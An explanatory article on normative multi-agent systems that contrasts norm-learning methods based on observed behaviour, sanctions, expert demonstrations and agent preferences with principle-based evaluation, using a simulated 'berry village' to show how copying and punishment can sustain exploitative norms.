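# Normative multi-agent systems: judging norms by ethical principles instead of copying observed behaviour

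## What is a norm in a system of many agents?

A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group follow and expect of one another, such as queueing at a counter or keeping to one side of a path. A normative multi-agent system is a group of artificial agents whose behaviour is influenced by norms. The agents may be warehouse robots, trading programs or simulated foragers in an experiment. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) describe the field as the intersection of research on normative systems and research on multi-agent systems. They combine the two because norms are a key element of human social intelligence, so artificial agents that work with people may need them too.

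Some person or process has to supply the norms. Descriptive methods take them from what agents already do, punish or prefer. Principle-based methods test norms or actions against an ethical standard stated independently of current behaviour. Researchers disagree about how far to trust each approach, and their disagreement is easy to misread because "norm" and "normative" have moral connotations in everyday English that they mostly lack in computer science.

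### Agents, rewards and policies

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot with some control over its own actions. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) cite Michael Wooldridge's account, in which an agent operates without direct human intervention, reacts to its environment, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents. This account doesn't imply consciousness or feelings. A multi-agent system puts several agents into one environment, where they may interfere with each other or need each other's help. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, give the example of mobile robots. Two robots' planned paths may cross, one robot may remove an object that another needs, or a load may be too heavy for one robot to lift alone.

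Many of the agents in this literature use reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is called a policy. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward it can expect, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than earlier ones. It has to work out which actions are good from the rewards alone, because nobody tells it which action was right.

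With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses a version in which each agent i has its own reward function R_i(s, a_i, s′), which assigns a number to the step from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a_i. The next state depends on all the agents' actions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan read the reward function as representing the agent's individual desires. Such an agent takes account of its neighbours only so far as they affect its own reward, unless a designer adds a term for them. Its best policy also shifts whenever the neighbours change theirs. Norms are useful partly because they make the neighbours easier to predict.

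### The berry village

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built a simulated world in which four agents, which differ in what they can reach, move about a grid that starts with twelve berries. In one version, tall agents can harvest only the berries in trees, and short agents only those on the ground. Each agent loses a little health at every step, regains some by eating, and dies when its health reaches zero. It can also throw a berry to another agent. An agent's observations include its own health, its stock of berries, the distance to the nearest berry and the well-being of every agent. Agents receive a positive reward for eating a berry and a negative one for dying.

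In a simpler version of the berry village, agents A and B are tall and pick four berries a day each, while C and D are short and pick two each. An agent needs one berry a day to stay alive. Each agent may keep its berries, share them, or take berries from another. (Taking is added here; the agents of Woodgate and colleagues can throw berries but cannot steal them.) One of two norms might settle in the village. Under a sharing norm, each tall agent gives one berry a day to a short agent. Under a tribute norm, each tall agent takes one berry a day from a short agent, and the short agent lets it happen.

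| Berries per day | A (tall) | B (tall) | C (short) | D (short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent keeps what it picks | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Sharing norm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tribute norm | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The village has twelve berries a day in every case and no agent starves, so either norm could last. Most people would call the sharing norm fair and the tribute norm exploitative.

### Three definitions of a norm

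Woodgate and colleagues define a norm as a behaviour that a society has adopted. A behaviour pairs a precondition with an action, for example "if a neighbour has fewer berries than you, throw it one". Norm emergence is the spread of a behaviour until a set share of the population has adopted it. Following earlier work, they set the share at 90%, which in a village of four means all four agents. This definition makes norms easy to measure, since an experimenter only has to count the agents that have adopted the behaviour.

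Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm as a classifier, a function that takes the history of an agent's states and actions and returns 0 if the history complies with the norm and 1 if it violates it. Under one of their norms, a cleaner that finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within the next 20 steps, and the function returns 1 if the deadline passes without any cleaning. For the sharing norm, the function would return 1 whenever a tall agent ends the day without having given a berry away. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, use a similar definition, in which a norm is a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. In their simulated cafés and shops, an agent can still walk out through the wrong door, but a red cross then marks it as an offender for everyone to see.

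A sanction is a positive or negative reaction to behaviour. A learning agent receives it as a change in reward. Li and colleagues, for example, subtract a penalty λ from the agent's task reward each time it violates the norm. If a berry from C's stock is worth 1 to A, and taking it always draws a sanction, A's net reward for taking it is 1 − λ, so A gains only if λ is below 1 and loses if it is above 1. Woodgate and colleagues also use self-directed sanctions, which an agent applies to itself without affecting any other agent. They compare the negative ones to guilt and the positive ones to happiness from helping others.

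Sanctions make sense only if agents can break the norm. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) treat the possibility of violation as part of the concept of a norm. For example, a passenger can board a train without a ticket and pay a fine if an inspector comes by. If boarding without a ticket were impossible, the ticket rule would be a feature of the environment rather than a norm.

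The remaining definition comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Its basic operators are O p, which means that p is obligatory, P p, which means that p is permitted, and F p, which means that p is forbidden. Each can be defined in terms of the others. For instance, p is forbidden when not-p is obligatory, and permitted when not-p is not obligatory. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms for learning agents, uses conditional norms of the form O(p | q), "p is obligatory given q". Such a norm becomes active when q follows from the available knowledge, and an agent violates it if p then fails to hold. A permission can create an exception to an obligation. For example, the village might oblige tall agents to share but permit a tall agent to keep everything on a day when it has picked only one berry.

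The thesis also distinguishes regulative norms, which are the obligations, permissions and prohibitions just described, from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. Before the village can forbid theft, it needs a constitutive norm under which a berry counts as the property of the agent who picked it.

The definitions differ on whether a norm still exists when agents stop following it. If A and B stop sharing, the sharing norm no longer exists under the behavioural definition, because the village no longer behaves that way. Under the deontic definition, the obligation can remain even though both tall agents break it every day. The classifier definition falls between the two. The function still sorts histories into 0s and 1s whatever anyone does, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tie it to practice through agents' beliefs. Each agent assigns probabilities to candidate norms according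 to how likely it thinks it is that all agents mostly comply with them.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adopts the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which an individual follows a social norm because it expects enough others to follow the norm, and expects those others to think it should do the same and perhaps to sanction it if it does not. A convention lacks the expectation of sanctions. A person follows a moral rule out of conviction, whatever others do.

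None of these definitions requires a norm to be good, and the tribute norm satisfies all of them. All four agents act on it, the tall by taking and the short by yielding, so the village has adopted the behaviour. A classifier can return 1 whenever C hides its berries. A logician can write O(C yields a berry | A reaches for one), which is a well-formed formula. If A expects C to yield and punishes it for refusing, and C knows this, Bicchieri's conditions can hold too.

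Li and colleagues go further and make their norms arbitrary on purpose, to test whether an agent can learn a norm it could not have known beforehand. Their fifty norms include rules about which door to leave by and which zigzag a queue should follow. They borrow the term "silly rules" for such norms and observe that people punish violations of silly rules as seriously as violations of rules that prevent real harm. If that is right, the severity of a sanction is poor evidence of a norm's merit.

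Andrighetto and colleagues come closest to an exception, since they count norms that promote shared values as a special type, moral norms. They also report a common view in the social sciences that norms define what the majority considers right or wrong. But what a majority considers right is still a fact about the majority, and the values a group shares may themselves favour tall people. Many norms also persist although they are inefficient or contested, according to the same volume.

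### Two meanings of "normative"

The word "normative" therefore has two senses. In "normative multi-agent system", it means that norms govern the system. In "normative ethics", it means ethically prescriptive. Woodgate and colleagues describe normative ethics as the study of practical ways to determine whether a course of action is ethically acceptable. The berry village under the tribute norm is a normative multi-agent system, but it would be unethical under most theories in normative ethics.

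The ethical sense of "norm" depends on the difference between descriptive and prescriptive statements. A descriptive statement is about how things are, such as "In this village, tall agents take a berry a day from short agents." A prescriptive statement is about how things ought to be, such as "Tall agents ought to leave the short agents' berries alone." Observation can show whether the descriptive statement is true. The is–ought problem is the question of whether any amount of observation could also support the prescriptive one.

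A sentence containing "must" can report a norm without endorsing it. "In this village a short agent must give up a berry" usually reports which norm is in force, and a visitor could accept the report as accurate and still think the practice wrong. Deontic formulas have the same ambiguity, because a programmer can read O p either as a command to the agents or as a record that such a command exists. When Andrighetto and colleagues contrast behaviour as it should be with behaviour as it is, "should" refers to the rules of the system in question, whatever they are. A principle-based method needs a "should" that does not depend on the village's rules. A principle such as maximin, which favours making the worst-off member as well off as possible, is meant to supply one.

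### Norms from designers and norms from interaction

A designer or an authority can set a norm for a group of agents, or the norm can emerge from their repeated interaction. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, the special issue edited by Villata (2018), Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan sort norms partly by origin. Legal norms need one body to issue them and another to enforce them. Social norms often emerge within a community, which then enforces them itself. Moral norms need neither an authority nor a society, because individuals reach them by reasoning or by internalising an outside standard.

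A 1995 paper by Shoham and Tennenholtz clarified the approach in which a designer sets the norms. They credit the idea of artificial social laws to earlier work by Moses and Tennenholtz. They began with two unsatisfactory ways of running many robots in one building. A single programmer could control every robot, but someone would have to reprogram them all whenever one joined or left. Or each programmer could work independently and let the robots negotiate at every encounter, which might mean negotiating at every step. A social law falls between these extremes. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two collide head-on, and they don't need to negotiate or consult a central controller.

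A law can also be too strict. The first traffic law in the paper makes all robots follow one another along a single winding route through every cell of an n-by-n grid. This prevents collisions and gets each robot to its goal in at most on the order of n² steps, but a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach a nearby cell. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore looked for laws that leave programmers as much freedom as coordination allows, and judged those laws by safety and efficiency.

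Two years later Shoham and Tennenholtz took up the other route, in which no designer picks the rule, in *On the Emergence of Social Conventions* (1997). Agents meet repeatedly, track the total reward they have received from each strategy, and choose the strategy with the highest total. For one class of games, the paper proves that a population following this procedure eventually converges on a convention that is rationally acceptable to its members. Its simulations use a basic coordination game, in which it mainly matters that everyone makes matching choices, as with driving on the left or the right. When both conventions serve everyone equally well, it hardly matters which one the population adopts. The berry village is a harder case, because A and B do better under tribute while C and D do better under sharing, and convergence alone gives no reason to prefer either.

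Researchers studying norms and agents began to meet under a common name in the 2000s. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005) records a symposium at the convention of AISB, a British society for AI research. Three seminars followed at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, in 2007, 2009 and 2012. According to the editorial *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, participants at the 2007 meeting noticed a shift from a legal view of norms to an interactionist one, which puts more emphasis on interactions between agents.

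Researchers still did not agree on the basic concepts. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, the report on the last of the three seminars, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2012) complain that many researchers were developing ad hoc concepts because they lacked a unified theory. The book that came out of the seminar a year later gives three definitions of a normative multi-agent system and calls complete consensus on the meaning of "norm" impossible.

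Researchers differ on whether the term "normative multi-agent systems" (MAS) covers both routes. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) uses "normative MAS" only for work on explicit, prescriptive rules and contrasts it with work on norm emergence. The wider usage, which Andrighetto and colleagues share, includes both.

Whether a norm is designed or emerges from interaction does not determine whether it is ethically good. A designer who works for the owner of A and B could write the tribute norm into all four programs. The sharing norm could emerge without a designer, for instance if tall agents sometimes have bad days and find that neighbours they have fed are more likely to feed them.

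## How do agents learn to cooperate from what others already do?

Suppose a fifth agent, E, joins the berry village after the sharing norm is established. Nobody has programmed the norm into E, but it can see tall agents give berries away, notice whom the group punishes, and perhaps find out what its neighbours prefer. Descriptive methods turn such observations into norms that a newcomer can follow. Some also work without a group that already has norms, because the agents can learn from one another until they agree.

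### Norms as an explanation for restraint

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method, agents learn norms by observing each other. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of norms, whose content it does not yet know. It treats behaviour that seems to go against an agent's own interest as evidence of a norm, and it combines this evidence from all the agents it observes. For example, a hungry agent that walks past a ripe berry may believe that a norm forbids picking it, although it may instead have spotted a better berry elsewhere.

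The learner starts with a list of candidate norms and a probability for each. When a neighbour acts, the learner compares how likely that action would be if a given norm held with how likely it would be otherwise. To get these likelihoods, it works out how the neighbour would plan. For each action open to the neighbour, it estimates Q, the total reward the neighbour could expect after taking that action, with a deduction for breaking the norm. It then takes the probability of each action to be proportional to exp(Q), which means that neighbours usually choose what is best for them but sometimes don't. Finally, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

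P(norm | action) = P(action | norm) × P(norm) / P(action)

In this example with invented numbers, E believes there is a 5% chance that the norm "do not pick in another's territory" holds. It expects a hungry agent to pass by a ripe berry in someone else's territory with probability 0.95 if the norm holds and 0.3 if it does not. After E sees a hungry agent pass by such a berry, its belief rises to (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95), or about 14%. Each further such observation multiplies the odds that the norm holds by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2.

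| Hungry agents seen passing by | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E's belief in the norm | 5% | 14% | 35% | 63% | 84% | 94% | 98% |

Picking the berry has probability 0.05 under the norm and 0.7 without it, so if the sixth agent picks it instead, that one violation lowers E's belief in the norm from 94% to about 54%.

The result depends mostly on the figure of 0.3, E's estimate of what an agent would do if no norm held. If the passing agents had just eaten, E might expect them to ignore the berry 90% of the time anyway, and five observations would raise its belief in the norm only from 5% to about 6%. The learner therefore needs a good idea of what its neighbours want before it can tell a norm from a lack of appetite, but it can learn a norm without knowing whether the norm is fair. A short agent that hands over a berry under the tribute norm also seems to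 act against its own interest, so E would learn that norm in the same way.

Learning that a norm exists does not by itself give an agent a reason to obey it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan supply the reason by design, by subtracting an expected violation cost from the agent's reward. For a single norm, an action that would break it has the adjusted reward

R′ = R − P(norm) × C

where R is the ordinary reward and C is the cost the designer attaches to a violation. With several norms, the expected costs add up. If a berry is worth 1 to E and C is 2, E gains from picking as long as its belief is below 50%. In the illustration, it would still pick after two observations and would stop after three.

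The full calculation is impractically large. The experiments use 68 candidate norms, which gives 2^68 possible sets of norms, or about 3 × 10^20. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore update each norm separately, as if it were the only one. Each learner also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain, so it need not work out what every neighbour believes. Agents follow one of two rules that are simpler than weighing every possible violation. Under thresholding, an agent obeys a norm once its belief in that norm reaches 95%, which would take six observations in the illustration. Under sampling, an agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys them for a fixed number of steps, and draws again.

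### Apples, a river and 68 possible norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan adapted their test environment from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of simulated social situations. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple and loses 0.01 for each action. Apples regrow faster when other apples surround them and more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt, so the group does well only if some agents clean the river and all of them leave some apples unpicked. Each agent also has a territory marked on the grid, but the marks have no physical effect, so only a norm can keep other agents out. An agent's appearance identifies it as a cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian", which lets a norm assign duties by role.

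In the first experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms, including prohibitions on taking apples from another agent's territory and on emptying an orchard, a cleaner's duty to clean the river, and a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. A fourth agent watched them, starting with a belief of 5% in each of the 68 candidate norms. After 300 steps it had learned most of the five, but its average belief in the farmer's duty to pay reached only 40%. The farmer had to chase a moving cleaner and often failed to hand over the apples, so the learner tended to conclude that the duty did not exist.

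The learner also picked up many norms that nobody was following. By the end of the episode it had acquired, on average, 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the norms it had acquired were in force. The second figure was 6% when the experienced agents followed just one norm. Some of the extra norms were harmless because they overlapped with others, as a rule about a river that is 30% dirty overlaps with a rule about one that is 40% dirty. The learner updated each norm separately, so it could not detect the overlap. Other extra norms arose because the learner misread the cause of what it saw. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, and it inferred a norm against moving in those conditions. Such a norm does no harm while the river stays clean, but if the cleaner stopped, an agent that held it would have a reason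 to stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the millions needed by learners that use trial and error without a model of the environment. The gap is real, but the comparison is uneven because their learners started with a short list of norms that included the right ones, a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and a full view of everyone's actions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that their method also needs more computation at each step.

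The five norms did help the group. When they were in force, the agents' combined reward kept rising through the episode and few apple fields dried out, whereas fields dried out quickly without them. The duty to clean had a large effect, but prohibitions on eating apples in sparse areas made little difference, possibly because the group lost as much in uneaten apples as it gained in regrowth.

A further experiment tested whether norms survive when the agents who hold them are replaced. Six agents each lived for a fixed number of steps, and when one died, a newcomer with the same role and almost no belief in any norm took its place. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, but duties did not reliably survive even with lifespans of 600. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, while it could learn a general prohibition from all five other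 agents. The agents also redrew their norms every 10 steps, so an agent could drop a duty halfway through, which left newcomers with even less to observe.

The last experiment had no experienced agents. Three learners tried out norms they were unsure of, took each other's trials as evidence, and came to agree on some of them without any punishment. One of the most frequent results was a sensible duty for egalitarians to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. Another was a rule against moving while facing east. The paper lists this rule's frequency as 0.46%, but with 13 runs that figure makes sense only as the fraction 0.46, or about 6 runs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute such "silly" norms partly to the agents' built-in aversion to breaking any norm they believe in, which helps keep pointless norms going.

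They claim that agents can learn, sustain and converge on norms in this way, and that this can promote cooperation. They don't claim the resulting norms are good, and note that some norms are harmful. In their discussion, they suggest that more capable agents should also reason about what a norm is for and when it makes sense to follow it.

### Learning from what the group punishes

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left punishment out of their experiments, reasoning that a designer can usually build a machine to want to comply. That does not help with agents that belong to somebody else. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had such agents in mind in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, which uses road traffic as its running example. Competing companies may be unwilling to share what their cars are trained to maximise, and human drivers cannot publish their rewards,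 but all of them can honk a horn that others nearby will hear.

Their agents punish each other with a "zapping beam". An agent with another in range can fire, which counts as disapproval, or hold its fire, which counts as approval. All agents receive a record of these events, including what the agent deciding whether to fire could see at the time. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts from a single image whether the group would punish the agent in view.

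Because the classifier alone doesn't change behaviour, Vinitsky and colleagues add an incentive to punish in line with the group. An agent that fires receives a bonus α if its classifier puts the probability of group disapproval at 0.5 or higher, and a penalty β if the probability is lower. An agent that doesn't fire receives neither. In the main experiments, β was twice α. The beam itself gives agents a reason to comply. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. If a second hit follows soon afterwards, the target loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps.

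The agents played two games that require both effort and agreement. In the first, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field. Everyone therefore gains if the group settles on one colour, but the agents disagree about which, because half get double reward from red berries and half from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the second game, a version of Clean Up, apples grow well only if the agents clean one of two types of pollution and leave the other alone. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it did last, and an agent that has just been eating turns grey.

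With the classifier and the motive to punish in place, groups in the first game moved towards a single berry colour, whose share of the field rose above 50% on average. In the second game, they settled on one type of pollution. In both games, agents earned higher combined rewards than agents that used the same learning algorithm without the two additions, even after subtracting the rewards lost to being zapped. The number of zaps was about the same in the first game and went up in the second, so the gain must have come from a change in whom the agents zapped. For example, agents that planted the dominant colour became less likely to be zapped than agents that planted nothing, which gave free-riders a reason to start planting.

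Vinitsky and colleagues describe this as a bandwagon effect. Early in training, agents act almost at random and may happen to zap grey agents, for example, slightly more often than others. The classifiers learn this pattern, the bonus rewards agents for repeating it, and the pattern grows stronger until agents avoid being grey. Because chance decides which pattern grows, a group can settle on a norm that coordinates its members but leaves them all worse off than another norm would have. Some groups settled on blue berries, although every agent would have preferred red or green.

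The benefit also depended on the set-up. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves still did better than the baseline, but not as well as agents with the full public record. Making the bonus and the penalty equal reduced the combined reward slightly. The most restrictive condition was that the classifier had to stop learning after 50 million steps. If it kept learning, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why. One possibility is that free-riding disappeared quickly while agents kept zapping somewhat at random, so they hit cooperators and the classifiers learned to mark them for punishment. Another is that the networks forgot how to treat behaviour that no longer occurred.

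Freezing the classifier works in a game whose rules never change. It would be a serious limitation on a real road, where customs change and part of the appeal of a public record is that cars could adapt to them. The method also relies on a visible cue, the grey colour that identifies a free-rider, and most free-riders have no such marker. A classifier that sees one image at a time also cannot learn a norm about a sequence of actions.

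In the simulation by Vinitsky and colleagues, an act counts as a transgression only because the group has punished similar acts. They acknowledge that in some games their agents might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms, and they consider this an advantage for modelling real societies, which have many such norms. They also note that enforcing a norm takes resources, so even a harmless norm may not be worth having.

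Later work looked at milder reactions than zapping. Tzeng (2023), in the dissertation *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence*, argues that hints and messages help to regulate behaviour alongside sanctions. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, treat agents' reactions to satisfactory and unsatisfactory behaviour as a form of communication. In the berry village, a short agent might say that it is hungry, and a tall agent could learn from this what it would otherwise have learned from a punishment.

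### Learning from experts

An agent can also learn from a few chosen teachers instead of the whole group. One way to do this is inverse reinforcement learning, which takes examples of good behaviour and finds a reward function that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function from the start. Designers then no longer have to decide by hand how many points to deduct for a breach of privacy or a blocked corridor.

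Norms make this harder because they apply only in some circumstances. A household robot should respect privacy at the bathroom door but not at the kitchen door. A designer could add every relevant circumstance to the description of the environment, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. If each of ten party guests either wants a drink or does not, their preferences alone produce 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.

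*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by separating the task from the context. The method learns a reward function R_k for each norm, and an activation function that scores each norm based on the current state and context. The scores add up to 1. The agent then acts on the sum of the reward functions weighted by their scores, or on the one with the highest score. If guest 3 raises an empty glass, the score for "go to guest 3" should rise, and the robot goes to that guest. The number of reward functions grows linearly with the number of guests. In the experiments the running time did too, while the running times of three older methods grew exponentially.

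The experiments used simulated experts, with 500 demonstrations for each task. In one task, a robot waiter crossing a room to the kitchen had to serve guests who wanted something and avoid the others. Early in training it approached guests whether or not they needed anything, but it eventually behaved much like the expert. In the other task, a supply car followed a marathon runner and had to meet the runner at a supply stop only if the runner paused there. With five possible stops, the car learned to help while seldom getting in the way. The one older method that was fast enough to compare never learned to tell the two situations apart.

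Guo and colleagues assume that the experts comply with the norms, and they compare the method to a child learning from well-behaved adults. The comparison is apt, but someone still has to decide which experts behave well. The experiments measure how closely the agent matches its teacher, so even a perfect score would not show that the teacher was worth copying. They list learning from bad examples as future work, though mainly to capture prohibitions and reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

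A more recent criticism, made in the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, is that most methods that learn norms from observation do not properly separate a norm from the context in which it applies. If the people affected later want the norm to apply in different circumstances, they have no distinct condition to edit. Guo and colleagues separate the two more than most, but their activation function is a small neural network, so changing one of its conditions by hand would be hard. The thesis also describes an approach that uses observed behaviour only to estimate the relative importance of norms already written as logical statements. These norms are easier to inspect, but someone has to write them first.

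### Starting from what agents prefer

The methods so far infer norms from behaviour. Others start from how much agents care about each other and let norms emerge from the interactions that follow. A common tool is social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person weighs their own payoff against someone else's. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives it as

U = w_s p_s + w_o p_o

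where p_s and p_o are the payoffs to oneself and to the other person, and w_s and w_o are the weights on them, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. An individualist has weights of 1 and 0, and an altruist 0 and 1. A cooperative person weighs both payoffs equally, at about 0.71 each. A competitive person has weights of about 0.71 and −0.71, and so counts another's loss as a gain. In studies of people, this measure has predicted cooperation in social dilemmas and donations to charity.

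In the berry village, suppose a berry is worth 1 to well-fed A and 2 to hungry C. If A gives the berry to C, A's utility changes by −w_s + 2w_o.

| A's orientation | Change in A's utility from giving | Does A give? |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | +2.0 | Yes |
| Cooperative | +0.7 | Yes |
| Individualist | −1.0 | No |
| Competitive | −2.1 | No |

A sharing norm can emerge without punishment if both tall agents are cooperative, but it needs other support, such as a sanction, if both are individualists. The norms that emerge therefore depend on the mix of orientations in the population. In *Fleur* (2022), Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh studied this dependence for norms such as vaccination and mask wearing, where the person who bears the inconvenience is often not the one who benefits most. They argued that research on norm emergence had paid little attention to these orientations.

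Preferences can also guide whoever sets the sanctions. Woodgate and colleagues group a 2020 method by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz with Fleur because both appeal to individuals' or societies' preferences among values. In that method, a central component revises the sanctions while the system is running. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, object that a central component is a single point of failure, which means the sanctions are no longer revised if it breaks down.

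Tzeng makes a stronger claim for preference-based methods than Oldenburg, Vinitsky and their co-authors make for theirs. She claims in her dissertation that aligning AI with social values enables it to make ethical decisions. Woodgate and colleagues disagree because a preference is still a fact about the people who hold it. Tzeng's claim is more plausible for some populations than for others. Aligning agents with the values of a cooperative village will tend to produce sharing, but the same method gives agents in a competitive village a reason to harm each other.

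In a related framework, Exanna, agents consider their own values and those of others when they explain their actions and when they judge another agent's explanation. In simulations, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh found that this improved conflict resolution, social experience, privacy and flexibility, especially when agents had to justify departing from a norm. An agent that hears why a neighbour broke a norm has more information than E in the Bayesian illustration, which could only count a violation as evidence that the norm did not exist.

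### From inference to compliance and conversation

Some work from 2025 and 2026 takes up problems that the earlier experiments set aside, including how large the cost of violating a norm should be. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan set this cost by hand, and they observe that a sufficiently high cost can guarantee that a norm remains stable once agents believe in it strongly enough. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes "normative restraining bolts", which penalise a learning agent for breaking norms it has been given. In the earlier version, designers had to tune the penalties by trial and error, conflicts between norms made the tuning harder, and every change in the norms meant training the agent again. The newer version treats each norm as a separate objective for the agent to learn. It addresses the step after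 inference, since an agent that has worked out a norm correctly may still fail to follow it.

*NormGym* uses arbitrary rules to test whether agents can infer a norm they could not have guessed. Its visible marks on offenders work much like the public sanctions of Vinitsky and colleagues.

Language models also changed what agents can learn from. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had suggested that a language model could store a norm as an ordinary sentence and judge whether behaviour complied with it, which would remove the need for a fixed list of 68 candidates. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) reports simulations in which agents built on language models talked to each other, adopted norms such as not smoking indoors, and planned their days accordingly. Norms emerged in every run, and conflicts almost vanished after an early surge. Norms about what people usually do were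 harder to establish than norms about what people approve of. Tipping after meals, for instance, split the agents at first but became the norm in every run, largely because agents called "norm entrepreneurs" promoted it to the others.

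## When does copying spread a harmful norm?

If E joins a village that practises tribute instead of sharing, it will learn tribute by the same methods. The harm depends on the kind of norm. An arbitrary norm has alternatives that would serve everyone just as well. A wasteful norm burdens members without benefiting anyone. An exploitative norm benefits some members at the expense of others. The table shows one invented norm of each kind in the berry village, where tall agents pick four berries a day and short agents pick two.

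| Berries per day | A (tall) | B (tall) | C (short) | D (short) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary: pick the eastern bushes first | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Wasteful: throw one berry a day into the river | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Exploitative: tribute | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Nobody has a reason to resist the first norm. Everybody would gain if the second disappeared, but an agent that stopped following it on its own might be punished. A and B gain from keeping the third going, while C and D lose. We can therefore learn only part of what we want to know about exploitative norms from an experiment on arbitrary ones.

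### Copying the majority

As an illustration, suppose that every agent in a large population follows either norm X or its alternative, norm Y. In each round, every agent looks at three others chosen at random and adopts whatever at least two of them do. If a share p of the population follows X, all three follow X with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p). The share that follows X in the next round is therefore

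p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm that starts at 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 71.6% | 80.3% | 89.9% | 97.2% |
| Norm that starts at 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 19.7% | 10.1% | 2.8% |

The formula depends only on p. If tribute starts at 60% and sharing at 40%, sharing dies out; if the starting shares are reversed, tribute dies out. An exact 50–50 split would last, but any small lead grows by about half in each of the first few rounds. A norm that starts at 51% passes the usual 90% threshold for emergence in the tenth round. Chance events at the start can therefore decide which norm a population ends up with.

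The harmful norm grows because agents copy the majority. If each agent copied one random neighbour instead, a norm followed by 60% of agents would stay at about 60% in a large population. In a small population, chance would eventually eliminate the norm or spread it to everyone, and it would still be more likely to spread to everyone, with a probability of 60%.

An agent could instead copy whoever does best, but it would then consider only the payoffs of the agent it imitates. In the tribute village, the best-fed agents are the ones that take berries from others. A newcomer that imitates them learns to take berries without counting the ones that C and D lose.

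The Bayesian learner of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan is more sophisticated, but its update has no term for fairness either, since it uses only a prior and the likelihood of what the learner sees. A designer could give unfair norms a very low prior, but observation would soon outweigh it. In the earlier illustration, E needed six observations to raise its belief from 5% to above 95%. If it started at 0.1%, it would need nine. A low prior would also be the wrong remedy, because tribute may be the norm in force, and E is better off knowing that. The harm comes when the designer makes E comply with any norm it believes strongly enough to be in force.

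Agents that learn from old records may also learn outdated norms, a problem that *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses. Some researchers train agents on texts that show people following norms, such as children's stories, but stories from even ten years ago may reflect parenting norms that have since gone out of fashion. Suppose a norm changed three years ago and a collection of texts covers the past twenty years evenly. About 85% of the relevant examples would then show the old norm, and a learner that follows the majority of its examples would adopt it. Robots trained this way could perpetuate a norm after people have abandoned it. This argument is hypothetical and not based on an experiment.

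### Punishment supports good and bad norms alike

C and D lose by paying tribute, so copying alone may not keep them compliant, but punishment can. C loses one berry each day it pays, so it does better to pay if it would lose more than one berry on average by refusing. A also loses one berry a day under the sharing norm, so a penalty averaging slightly more than one berry is enough to sustain either norm.

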